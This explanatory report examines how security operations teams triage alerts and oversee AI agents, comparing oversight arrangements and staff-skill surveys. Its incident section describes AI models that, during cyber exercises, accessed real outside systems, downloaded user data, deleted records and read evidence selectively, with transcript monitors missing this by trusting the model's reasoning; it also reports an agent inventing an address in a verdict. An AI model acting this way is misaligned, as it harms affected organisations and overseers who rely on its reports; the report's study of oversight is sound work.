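# Workforce readiness for overseeing AI agents in security operations teams

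## What a security operations team does and what overseeing an AI agent involves

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organizations run their own, and others pay an outside firm for the service. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides the work into five stages: collecting data, detecting possible threats in it, triaging the resulting alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that completes a task by choosing and carrying out a series of steps with software tools. In some SOCs, agents now do part of the triage and investigation, and human analysts are expected to check their work.

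### Where alerts come from and who handles them

Endpoint tools run on laptops and servers and report suspicious programs or logins. Network sensors report suspicious traffic. Both send their reports to a central log system called a SIEM (security information and event management), which also collects ordinary activity logs. Analysts use the SIEM to search all these records in one place, and it raises its own alerts when events from several sources match a rule.

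The next step is alert triage, which means deciding whether an alert shows a real attack or harmless activity and whether to pass it on for deeper investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Tier 1 analysts, who are usually junior, do the triage. Tier 2 analysts investigate the incidents that tier 1 passes up, and tier 3 analysts hunt for attackers and do forensic work. Real teams often depart from this arrangement. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the US non-profit MITRE, reports that there are thousands of security operations centers and that no two are organized exactly alike.

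SOCs rarely publish their alert counts, but *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyzes 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has a nine-person security team. The team's tools produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 percent of the alerts were connected to a successful attack, and at least 27 percent came from attacks that failed. Another 49 percent were benign triggers, meaning that the rule fired correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The proportions will differ elsewhere, since this is one research network that is unusually open to outsiders, and from 2020 an automatic system dealt with some of the alerts before any person saw them.

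Benign triggers explain why better detection rules alone would not empty the queue. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners, who attributed most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers. Telling a benign trigger from an attack takes knowledge of the particular organization. False alarms also outnumber real ones because attacks are rare. If one event in 10,000 belongs to an attack, a detector that catches every attack but wrongly flags 1 percent of all other events will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

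### What mistakes cost

Triage can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless event judged to be a threat, and it mostly wastes time. In a user study reported in *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated attack investigation, people needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. A false negative is a real threat judged harmless, which leaves the attacker inside. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for investigation agents, gives detecting real attacks three times the weight of dismissing harmless alerts. According to the same paper, human tier 2 analysts detect roughly 85 to 90 percent of real attacks and correctly reject 70 to 80 percent of harmless alerts.

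The two errors also differ in how likely anyone is to discover them. A false positive goes to a more senior analyst, who will probably find the mistake. But a closed alert may get no further review (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*), so a false negative can go unnoticed until the damage appears.

A correct alert also does little good if nobody acts on it in time. In March 2023 an employee of Capita, a British outsourcing company, accidentally downloaded a malicious file. A high-priority alert followed within ten minutes, according to the UK data protection regulator's statement *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (ICO, 2025). Capita took 58 hours to quarantine the device, against a target of one hour, and the attacker stole personal information on 6.6 million people. The regulator found Capita's SOC understaffed.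 According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary of the decision, often only one analyst was on shift, and isolating the device within four hours would likely have prevented the later stages of the attack.

### How an agent works through one alert

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Five Eyes countries, distinguishes agents from ordinary generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use. An agent connects the model to other software so that it can plan and take actions without a person stepping in.

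For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two researchers worked as tier 1 analysts in a university SOC, built one such agent, called the Companion, around the team's existing routine, and then let experienced analysts use it on live tickets. The paper reprints a real alert of the kind the Companion handled. A machine on campus had connected to a web address that matched the default naming pattern of a Cloudflare service for making internal resources reachable from the internet. Attackers have abused this legitimate service, and the alert included a request for the university to confirm that the traffic was authorized.

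The table shows how an agent handles such an alert, though the order of the lookups varies. The Companion could not take the actions in the last row.

| Step | What the agent does | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Retrieves the alert with its times and addresses | Keep the alert away from the agent, or add facts it lacks |
| Query the logs | Searches the SIEM for the internal machine that made the connection | Check the search terms and time window, or ask for a wider search |
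| Look up the outside address | Asks reputation services whether others have reported it as malicious | Compare the agent's claim with the service's own page |
| Identify the device | Matches the internal address to a device, then to its registered owner | Confirm that the record fits the time of the alert |
| Draft a verdict | Writes a report with an assessment, evidence and a recommendation | Correct the verdict, reject it or investigate by hand |
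| Act | Isolates the machine or disables the owner's account | Refuse beforehand, or reverse the action afterwards |

Each lookup depends on the one before, so an early mistake leads to later ones. If the log search returns the wrong machine, the device lookup will name the wrong owner, and an agent with enough permissions could then disable the wrong account.

An agent can also complete every step of a run correctly and still not reach an answer. The Companion marked many of these tunnel alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 15 of them as benign. The analysts knew that students on a university network run their own devices and that such tunnels are ordinary there, but none of the Companion's tools could provide this information.

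### Agents that read and agents that change things

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the set of systems and operations the agent can use through its tools, and autonomy is how far it decides its own course. Within the action-space, the main distinction is between reading and writing. An agent with read-only access can search logs and retrieve records, while one with write access can alter them or change the state of a machine or an account.

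All of the Companion's tools were read-only. Banstola and colleagues conclude that a failed run wastes an investigation but leaves the SOC's systems untouched. They are right about the systems, but a read-only agent can still do harm by misleading an analyst. If its draft calls an attack benign and the analyst agrees, the attacker remains in the systems.

Write access makes false alarms more harmful. *SIR-Bench* treats a false alarm as wasted time with no direct security harm, which is true while a person decides how to respond. Once an agent can isolate machines on its own verdict, a false alarm can take a working server offline. Closing a ticket is also a write action. It looks like the mildest one, but if an agent mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and closes the ticket, nobody will be looking for the attack.

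### Four forms of oversight

**Approval before each action.** The agent stops and issues an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse its next action. This is the only one of the four arrangements that reliably requires a person's decision before every change, so it can prevent a wrongful isolation or a deleted record. It doesn't catch omissions, because an agent that overlooks an attack proposes no action and triggers no prompt, unless closing an alert also needs approval. Prompts also bring back the staffing problem, since an agent that must wait for permission to isolate a machine at night is as slow as the one analyst on shift. IMDA therefore recommends requiring approval at significant points, such as irreversible or out-of-character actions, and refusing by default when no approver can be reached.

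**Review of finished verdicts.** The agent investigates alone, and a person reads its report before the ticket closes, as in the university SOC. The reviewer can stop a wrong verdict, whether a false alarm or a missed attack, but cannot undo anything the agent did during the investigation, so this form suits read-only agents. A reviewer who relies only on the report will also miss evidence in any log the agent never searched.

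**Checks on a sample.** A team may re-examine a random sample of the agent's verdicts later and let the rest stand. This works well for estimating how often the agent errs and for noticing that it has got worse after a software update. It is weak protection against any particular attack. If an agent closes 1,000 alerts and two are real attacks, a random check of 50 has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of them, and the reviewer still has to recognize it.

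In **review by exception**, people see only the cases or actions that a rule or an automated check sends to them. This takes the least human effort per alert, but how well it works depends on the filter. Tsegai and colleagues tested a design in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. It passed 18.4 percent of 1,247 alerts to analysts and wrongly dismissed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts, or about seven of 225. Analysts would never have seen those seven, however well they reviewed the alerts they received. Five simpler designs each dismissed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts. The test replayed a single recorded campaign, most of it early scanning, so the rates may not carry over to other attacks.

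Teams can combine these forms. For example, a team might require approval before the agent isolates a machine, use exception rules to pick out routine closures for review, and check a random sample of the closures that no rule picked out.

### What makes oversight meaningful

Meaningful oversight is review by a person who has the information, skill, time and authority to notice a wrong action and change the outcome. If any of these is missing, the review can fail, so a person's name on an approval does not show that they could have stopped a mistake.

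*Information.* On one ticket, the Companion listed a suspicious web address that it had made up. The address appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup, but in the draft it looked like any other finding. An analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from, and could check because the Companion's interface kept every raw tool response. A reviewer with only the finished report would have had to repeat the investigation to find the error.

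In four of the five simpler designs that Tsegai and colleagues studied, agents dismissed at least 88 percent of attack alerts when their searches for surrounding activity returned nothing. An empty result can mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong log or the wrong hour. An analyst who has never run such searches may lack the skill to consider both possibilities, and may read "no records found" as reassurance even with all the relevant facts on the screen.

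Overseeing an agent takes staff time. Capita's alert was correct, but it waited 58 hours. If an agent had written an excellent report on it, the report would have joined the same queue for the same thinly staffed shift.

An analyst who oversees an agent needs the authority to act on its errors. If only the daytime platform team may pause the agent or restore access, a night analyst who sees that it has disabled the wrong employee's account cannot correct the error until morning. MITRE advises every SOC to obtain a charter, signed by executives, that sets out its authority to act. In a July 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asks organizations to have a way to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions.

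A reviewer with all four can still stop paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or lack of output, over other evidence. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry, links it to over-trust in systems that have performed reliably in the past. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention after many approval prompts, most of them harmless. Both probably get worse as agents improve, because a reviewer sees more correct cases between errors.

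The direct measure of a reviewer's performance is the catch rate, the share of an agent's errors that the reviewer detects. If an agent gets 20 verdicts in 1,000 wrong and the reviewer spots 12, the catch rate is 60 percent and eight errors go through. In live work, nobody knows how many errors the agent has made. Researchers and managers can get around this by planting mistakes, called seeded errors, among real or realistic cases.

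IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, which is easier but doesn't measure the same thing. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping the agent's decisions, but a very accurate agent would also have a low rate. A high rate is ambiguous too, because reviewers may disagree with the agent when it hasn't clearly made a mistake. In the university study, the analyst judged seven of the 108 tickets benign when the Companion had judged them malicious. The researchers found a clear error by the Companion in only one of the seven and regarded the other six as judgment calls.

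### Four incidents at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human input between the models' actions. In one incident a model mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

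These were attack exercises, which are very different from alert triage, and they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models. The company considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. Still, the incidents show that a review can come too late to protect the affected organizations, even if the reviewer can still inform them. Anthropic learned of the incidents by searching old transcripts. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff identified only in August.

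The company also tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live blocking monitors caught them reliably. A set of monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because they accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic's staff at first made a similar mistake. Their July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the events as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers re-ran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish the task. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what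 a model believed based on the model's own statements. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

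## Three views of who should check the agents' work

When Anthropic looked into its four incidents, one set of automated monitors and the company's own staff both turned out to give too much weight to what the model had written about its situation. So neither software nor people are obviously safe as checkers.

ISC2 and the SANS Institute, which certify and train security staff, want trained analysts to validate what agents produce. Anthropic and a researcher at Microsoft want automated checks to handle routine output, so that people see mainly the exceptions. A group of academic and industry researchers emphasizes the agents' permissions and the analysts' working conditions, which it says organizations should arrange so that a person can still check what matters. The three views differ mainly in emphasis, and most of their holders would accept some of the others' measures.

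### Analysts should validate what agents produce

ISC2 is a membership organization for cybersecurity professionals that runs certification exams. The SANS Institute teaches security courses and surveys SOCs every year. Put together from several statements, their case runs like this:

1. An agent's output can be wrong and still look finished and confident.
2. Recognizing that it is wrong takes investigative judgment and knowledge of the particular organization, which trained analysts have.
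3. Somebody has to answer for a security decision, and a machine cannot.
4. Therefore trained analysts should validate what agents produce, and people should make the critical decisions.

In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". He argues that SOCs have always relied on experts to interpret what their tools produce, and that the ability to verify and challenge that output matters more as AI produces more of it. Cristian-Mihai Vidu, a SANS instructor who comments in the same report, adds that AI builds on core investigative skills and does not replace them. Both men teach this work, but these are their opinions. SANS surveyed 444 practitioners about staffing, tools and workflows but did not test whether they could spot a wrong verdict.

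There is firmer evidence that local knowledge matters. Banstola and colleagues worked as analysts themselves and found that triage combined formal procedures with knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. For example, their agent could not settle the harmless tunnel alerts without such knowledge. But an organization could write some of it into the agent's instructions, so the analysts' advantage may shrink.

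In a conversation that ISC2 (2026) published between two of its members, Daniel Marques argued that AI systems should not make critical decisions independently, because nobody can hold a machine accountable for its actions. He and Christopher Pope also wanted every AI system to have a designated owner. They left it to security and governance teams to decide when a case needs human review, particularly where a decision has serious operational, financial or strategic consequences, and did not ask for a person to check everything.

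Employers have not settled the matter as clearly as the argument suggests. ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) surveyed 856 professionals who use AI at work. Half said their organization ultimately holds human decision-makers accountable when an AI recommendation leads to a wrong outcome. About a fifth said it depends on how severe the problem is, and others reported ambiguity or no clear owner. ISC2's press release (2026) presents these answers under the words "Accountability remains human-led", which is generous given that only half of respondents said so.

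Nearly a quarter of the same respondents said they are often or very often expected to act on AI output without fully understanding where it came from. That is a problem for the argument, because accountability is a good reason to want a person to decide but doesn't make the person decide well. If an employer makes one analyst responsible for a thousand closed alerts a day, more than any analyst could read, the analyst can be blamed for mistakes but can't actually check the work.

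ISC2 and SANS would both gain if employers accepted the argument. ISC2 is developing a certification in AI security, and its call for volunteers to help write the certification appears on the same page as the members' conversation. SANS sells the courses that its instructors advertise in their comments.

### Automated checks should handle routine output

Anthropic and Microsoft start from the behavior of reviewers:

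1. Most of what an agent does or concludes is harmless.
2. People who review a long run of mostly harmless items begin to approve them out of habit.
3. Their attention is limited, so every routine item leaves less of it for the items that matter.
4. An automated check can examine every item without getting tired.
5. Therefore automated checks should handle routine output, and people should see the exceptions and the high-stakes actions.

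Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before it ran most commands. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would take over most of these approvals. The company reports that users approve nearly all of the prompts, and it infers that many are clicking by reflex. It also reports that users push back far more often when Claude shows them a whole plan. Its complaint is therefore about approval prompts, since people who approve those carelessly can still review a plan with care.

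In auto mode, a separate AI model called a classifier allows or blocks each action. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the approval prompts return. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. By contrast, the monitors that would have missed the most serious of the four incidents did read the model's reasoning.

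Anthropic (2026) argued in a March filing to the US standards agency NIST that a user who has to approve each step saves little time and could almost as easily do the work unaided. The company wanted people to set direction, review plans and results, and step in when something goes wrong. It also wanted to keep approval prompts where they are still useful.

Microsoft's case is closer to SOC work. Employees report suspicious emails to the security team, and most of those emails are harmless. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) defends "resolve-benign", an arrangement in which the agent closes the reports it judges harmless and analysts see only the ones it judges malicious. He argues that this gives analysts more time for dangerous emails. He also argues that analysts tend to agree with a verdict of "not malicious" when they see one, so showing them these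 emails adds work and little protection.

Both companies favor review by exception, but they arrange it differently. Anthropic puts a second system between the agent and its action. In Microsoft's arrangement, the triage agent's own verdict determines what people see, so if the agent mistakes a phishing email for a newsletter, the analysts won't see that email.

Both sources have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the use of Claude, and its announcement promotes auto mode as a way to leave the agent working for longer and get more code written. Bono works for Microsoft and was testing a Microsoft product that already closed the emails it judged harmless. These interests don't make the premise about attention false. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on coding agents, makes the same point with a thought experiment in which one automated guard sends its reviewer five actions a day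 and another sends five hundred. It concludes that the busier guard provides more oversight but a worse outcome, because each extra request makes the reviewer more likely to approve actions without properly checking them. The paper names security alert triage as one of the fields where this matters, because the judgments are subjective and their outcomes become known late.

The premise about automated checks is less well supported. Anthropic's engineers report that in most of the misses they examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. Judging what a user meant to authorize requires something close to the local knowledge that ISC2 and SANS want a person to supply. In its filing, Anthropic similarly concedes that whether an action is consequential often depends on circumstances the model does not have access to.

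Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight. A SOC that buys both its triage agent and the automated check on that agent from outside would be in much the same position.

Finally, Anthropic's case is about programming, where the danger usually comes from something the agent does. In triage, the agent may overlook an attack, and neither an approval prompt nor a classifier that screens actions would catch this, because there is no action to block.

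### The work should leave a person able to check what matters

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that people review agents badly and draw a different conclusion from it. Two of them work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the third at the research institute Data & Society. They blame the way companies now build and deploy agents:

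1. Oversight takes attention, a current grasp of what the agent is doing, and skill in the underlying work.
2. Agents as companies now build and use them wear down all of these.
3. Warnings to be careful, or better explanations from the agent, do not restore them.
4. Developers and employers can change what an agent may do alone, what the reviewer sees and when, and how the reviewer's job works.
5. Therefore they should arrange permissions and work so that a person can still check what matters.

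Most of the paper defends the second premise, summarized as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them. The overseer has to follow all this, judge each step as an expert would and foresee what might go wrong, often while trying to get their own task done. Under that load, people take shortcuts, such as assuming that a fluent report is correct.

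Automation also has a slower effect, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. In a SOC, an analyst might spend a year reading agents' reports on ordinary alerts, run few log searches of their own, and then have to judge an unusual intrusion that the agent has missed.

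Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve reports that read smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes when they train the next version, the system will learn to write reports that are easy to approve, and reviewers will scrutinize them even less. The paper presents this as a risk and does not show that it has happened in any product.

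The recommendations are more practical than the slogan suggests. Some are for developers:

- Reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's.
- The agent stops for explicit verification before a consequential step.
- Written limits set out what it may do without approval.
- It groups related actions, so that a person can judge them together.
- Software checks whatever needs no judgment.

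The last of these would have helped at the university SOC. A simple program could have checked every web address in the agent's draft against the alert and the lookups, and flagged the one the agent had made up.

The authors recommend that employers have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. Reviewers should have the relevant expertise and should not benefit when the output is approved. Managers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The authors also suggest planting errors, which they call canaries, and responding to missed ones with a break, a rotation or retraining. They warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better.

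Having reviewers commit to a verdict first is an alternative to Microsoft's arrangement. If analysts tend to agree with an agent's verdict of "harmless" because they have seen it, a team can take the email away from the analyst, as Bono proposes, or hide the verdict until the analyst has decided. Hiding the verdict keeps an independent check, but the analyst still does most of the work that the agent was meant to save.

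Only a small part of the paper covers permissions. Banstola and colleagues at the University of South Florida make the more concrete case for restricting them. They kept their agent's tools read-only. An analyst would have to sign the closing report and be responsible for it even if the agent had supplied wrong information, so the team automated evidence gathering but not the decision. They also had the agent present evidence in the form analysts already used, reasoning that automation is pointless if checking a report takes more effort than working the ticket by hand. ISC2 could cite most of this in support of its own view.

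*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws its evidence from programming, education, medicine and older research on automation, with none from alert triage. It addresses three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper's reply relies partly on self-reports, including a blog post and a Reddit thread. Its better reply is that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize an action in the middle of a plan that is already running. The second objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. The paper argues that these help but cannot eliminate the fatigue of a long session, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. The paper responds that this depends on advances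 nobody has yet demonstrated, while current rules already require oversight.

Staff time is a harder objection to answer, and the paper barely discusses it. Breaks, rotation and unassisted practice all take analysts away from the queue. Capita often had a single analyst on shift, who would have had nobody to rotate with.

### Where the views agree

All three groups want a person involved when the stakes are high, but not to approve every step. ISC2's members reserve human review for consequential decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its engineers write that auto mode does not replace careful human review of those changes. Mitchell and colleagues want explicit verification before an agent begins a consequential course of action.

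The same position is common across the industry. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, summarize more than 80 comments that companies and other organizations filed with NIST in March 2026. Commenters repeatedly recommended that human oversight increase with an agent's autonomy and with the stakes. The signature company Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint. The controls commenters recommended most often were least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), isolation, and controls that operate while the agent runs. Casper and colleagues likewise include least privilege, human oversight, and the ability to interrupt agents among ten principles for managing them.

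The sources also agree that fatigue is a problem, at least outside the statements from ISC2 and SANS. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the condition in which agents act faster than their overseers can keep up, and the overseers begin to review by reflex. This can start long before a failure reveals it.

The three views agree less than they seem to about having people check high-stakes actions, because alert triage doesn't divide neatly into routine and high-stakes actions. Isolating a server is clearly high-stakes. Closing an alert is easy to reverse, so a filter for destructive or irreversible actions would probably let it through, even in the rare case where the alert was for a real attack. A team that sends only high-stakes cases to people has to decide whether to include closures, and that decision matters more than the general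 principle everyone accepts.

### The questions that divide them

The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts, and evidence could settle at least some of them.

| Question | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| Do security teams have the skills to check agents? | Analyst validation needs enough people who could investigate the alert themselves. A shortage favors sending them fewer cases. |
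| Do certifications and courses teach those skills? | If so, employers can train or hire the reviewers they lack. If not, a certificate says little about who can check an agent. |
| Do analysts have time? | Validating every verdict uses up hours that agents are meant to save. So do rotation and unassisted practice. |
| How often do reviewers catch an agent's errors? | A high catch rate supports analyst validation. A low one supports review by exception, unless something can raise it. |
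| Does training or redesigned work raise the catch rate? | Gains from training favor ISC2 and SANS, and gains from redesign favor Mitchell and colleagues. If neither helps, the case for automated checks gets much stronger. |
| Will the skills last? | All three views keep people for the hard cases. If analysts lose their skills, or never acquire them, those cases will reach people who cannot judge them. |

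Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Surveys record what managers and analysts believe they lack, and a syllabus lists what a course covers, but neither measures the share of an agent's mistakes that a team catches. That share could be high in a team that reports a serious skills shortage and low in one that is fully certified.

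## What skills security teams say they lack

Most security managers say their teams lack skills, but that can mean several different problems. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) separates skills gaps, where staff lack appropriate skills, from skills shortages, where too few people are available for the work. Overseeing AI agents requires finer distinctions. A team may have too few analysts, or plenty who can't investigate an intrusion well. Its analysts may be good investigators who know little about how language models fail. They may also know a lot about both subjects and still fail to catch an agent's wrong verdicts.

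Most of the evidence comes from four surveys. ISC2 runs a large annual workforce study, and its 2025 edition (ISC2, 2025) appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. SANS and its certification arm, GIAC, jointly produced *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026). Crowley's SOC survey is much smaller, but it reaches people who work in SOCs. The UK government commissions its survey from the polling company Ipsos and the consultancy Perspective Economics.

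| Survey | Who answered, and when | What it asked about skills |
|---|---|---|
| ISC2 workforce study | 16,029 people responsible for cybersecurity, mid-2025 | How serious the team's skill needs are, and which skills it needs |
| SANS and GIAC workforce study | 947 security leaders and HR staff, published in 2026 | Whether skills or hiring is the greater challenge, and how large the skills gap is |
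| Crowley's SOC survey | 444 practitioners and, separately, 69 executives, published in June 2026 | The biggest barrier the SOC faces, and which tool skills it wants in new hires |
| UK government survey | Representative telephone samples of businesses, charities, public bodies and cyber security firms, July to November 2024 | Whether organizations can carry out particular security tasks |

### Too few people

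For years the best-known number in this field was ISC2's "workforce gap", which ISC2 put at about 4.8 million people worldwide in 2024. ISC2 calculated it by subtracting the number of professionals already working from the number that participants said their organizations needed to be properly secure. The gap could therefore include positions that an organization had not advertised or had no money to fill, although many readers took it for a count of unfilled jobs.

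ISC2's 2025 study doesn't estimate the size of the staff shortage. ISC2 says it moved to more specific measures because respondents in 2024 and 2025 put the need for critical skills ahead of the need for more people. It doesn't say that the old method was wrong or that the shortage is over. Only 34 percent of respondents thought their team had the right number of staff, and 33 percent said their organization lacked the budget to staff the team adequately.

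The UK government also publishes a workforce gap, which it defines differently, as the net annual shortfall in people entering the profession. That gap fell from 11,100 in the 2023 report to 3,500 in 2024, then rose to 3,800 in 2025. The 2025 figure is less than 3 percent of a workforce of about 143,000. About 6,000 graduates now enter the field each year, while demand has slowed, with employers posting a third fewer core cyber security jobs in 2024 than in 2023.

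Cybersecurity job postings are falling in the United States too. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 postings in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4 percent from the same months of 2025. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports an especially large drop in postings for leadership roles. CyberSN, a staffing firm, notes that its figures count postings, not people.

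Job postings can fall while SOCs are still short of analysts, because employers stop advertising when they run out of money as well as when they have filled their posts. Hiring freezes were reported by 39 percent of ISC2's respondents. Fewer postings also don't mean that the industry is shrinking. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) reports that British cyber security firms increased their revenue by 11 percent in a year and employed the equivalent of 69,600 full-time staff.

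In the survey closest to SOC work, Crowley reports that a lack of skilled staff is the top operational challenge, but only 14 percent of practitioners named it. This is a weaker result than the survey's summary suggests. If the practitioners, like the executives, chose a single biggest barrier from a list of twelve, the other 86 percent thought something else was a bigger problem. "Lack of skilled staff" is also ambiguous, since it could mean unfilled positions or current staff who need training.

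Crowley also found that 59 percent of the executives believe management pays close attention to the SOC's hiring and retention needs, while only 32 percent of practitioners agree. The sample had only 69 executives, so 59 percent is about 41 people, but a 27-point gap is still too large to attribute to chance alone. Its meaning is less clear. Crowley treats the two groups as describing the same organizations, but SANS surveyed them separately, and the report gives no sign that anyone matched them by employer. He also writes that the gap has appeared every year the question was asked, although 2026 was the first year with a separate module for leaders. It is safer to conclude that most practitioners feel neglected on staffing, and that an executive's assurance about it is worth checking with practitioners.

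### Too little security skill

In ISC2's study, 59 percent of respondents said their team had critical or significant skill needs, up from 44 percent a year earlier. Only 5 percent said it had none. A decline in competence is unlikely to explain such a large rise in one year. Respondents judge their team's skills against what they think it should be able to do, so reported needs also grow when technology changes or expectations rise.

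Respondents linked these needs to problems at work. Twenty-six percent reported oversights in security processes, and a quarter said their organization had put underqualified or inexperienced people into roles to cover a shortage. A SOC that fills a reviewer's post this way may have someone approving an agent's verdicts who could not have reached them independently.

SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), the press release for its study, reports that 60 percent of organizations say their teams lack the right skills to face current threats. This figure, SANS's best known, is easy to misread because the survey asked respondents whether a skills gap in their current team or an inability to hire enough people was the greater challenge. A manager with a slight skills problem and no trouble hiring would count toward the 60 percent, and so, presumably, would a manager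 with neither problem who had to choose an answer.

SANS also asked how large the skills gap was. Nineteen percent of respondents reported no gap, and 33 percent reported a minor one. Another 35 percent reported a moderate gap, covering 10 to 29 percent of the skills their team required, and 13 percent reported a larger one. In total, just under half reported a gap that was moderate or larger.

The claim about breaches is less well supported. The press release states that 27 percent of organizations have suffered breaches as a direct result of capability gaps. This number comes from a list on which respondents ticked every impact that applied, and the chart's title refers to impacts "within the cybersecurity industry". Depending on how SANS worded the question, some respondents may have been thinking of the industry rather than their own employer. Those who did mean their own employer were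 giving an opinion about the cause. A breach might involve an unpatched server, a stolen password and a slow response, and the survey could not establish whether a more skilled team would have prevented it. The 27 percent figure shows that many managers blame breaches on skills, but it doesn't measure how many breaches better skills would prevent.

The UK survey is easier to interpret because it covers specific tasks. In the 2025 edition, 49 percent of businesses had a gap in basic skills such as setting up a firewall or detecting malware, and 30 percent had a gap in advanced skills such as forensic analysis and interpreting malicious code. Public sector organizations did better, at 14 and 21 percent. *Nine basic security tasks* (Heaton, 2026) summarizes the 2026 edition, which came out in September 2026. For that edition, Ipsos interviewed the person responsible for security at 982 businesses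 between August and October 2025, and 57 percent were not confident about at least one of nine basic tasks. They most often lacked confidence in detecting and removing malware, at 38 percent.

These national figures are weak evidence about SOCs, though. Heaton reports that only 24 percent of large businesses had a basic gap, and the typical small firm with a firewall problem has no SOC. The UK government's separate figures for cyber security firms are more relevant, because some of those firms monitor clients' systems. Among cyber security firms, 28 percent reported gaps in their employees' technical skills, compared with 18 percent in the 2021 report. Digital forensics was among the most common gaps.

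Crowley's hiring data has the most useful detail on alert triage. SOCs seek SIEM skills in new hires more than skills with any other technology, and nearly twice as much as skills with endpoint tools. Analysts need SIEM skills to repeat an agent's searches, but hiring demand is an indirect measure of what a team lacks, because teams also hire for skills they already have.

The people who run security teams say they lack the money and time for training. When SANS asked them for the main obstacle to closing skills gaps, 36 percent named budget, 21 percent named time, and 17 percent named difficulty finding qualified candidates. When asked specifically about obstacles to training, 60 percent cited lack of time. A SOC that hopes to save time with an agent may therefore first have to find time to train its staff to use it safely.

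### Too little knowledge of AI

AI was the most common skill need in ISC2's study at 41 percent, ahead of cloud security at 36 percent. Digital forensics and incident response, which is closer to what an alert investigator does, was at 22 percent, down three points from the year before.

The term "AI skills" covers several kinds of work. When ISC2 asked which AI skills security professionals need, 42 percent chose using AI to detect and respond to threats, and 39 percent chose using it for threat modeling and risk assessment. Defending AI models against attack, securing AI in cloud systems, and governance came next. SANS's respondents put governance, risk and compliance first, followed by protecting the data that AI systems use. Most of this work consists of protecting AI systems or writing rules for them, and someone could do it well without ever having checked an agent's verdict against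 the logs.

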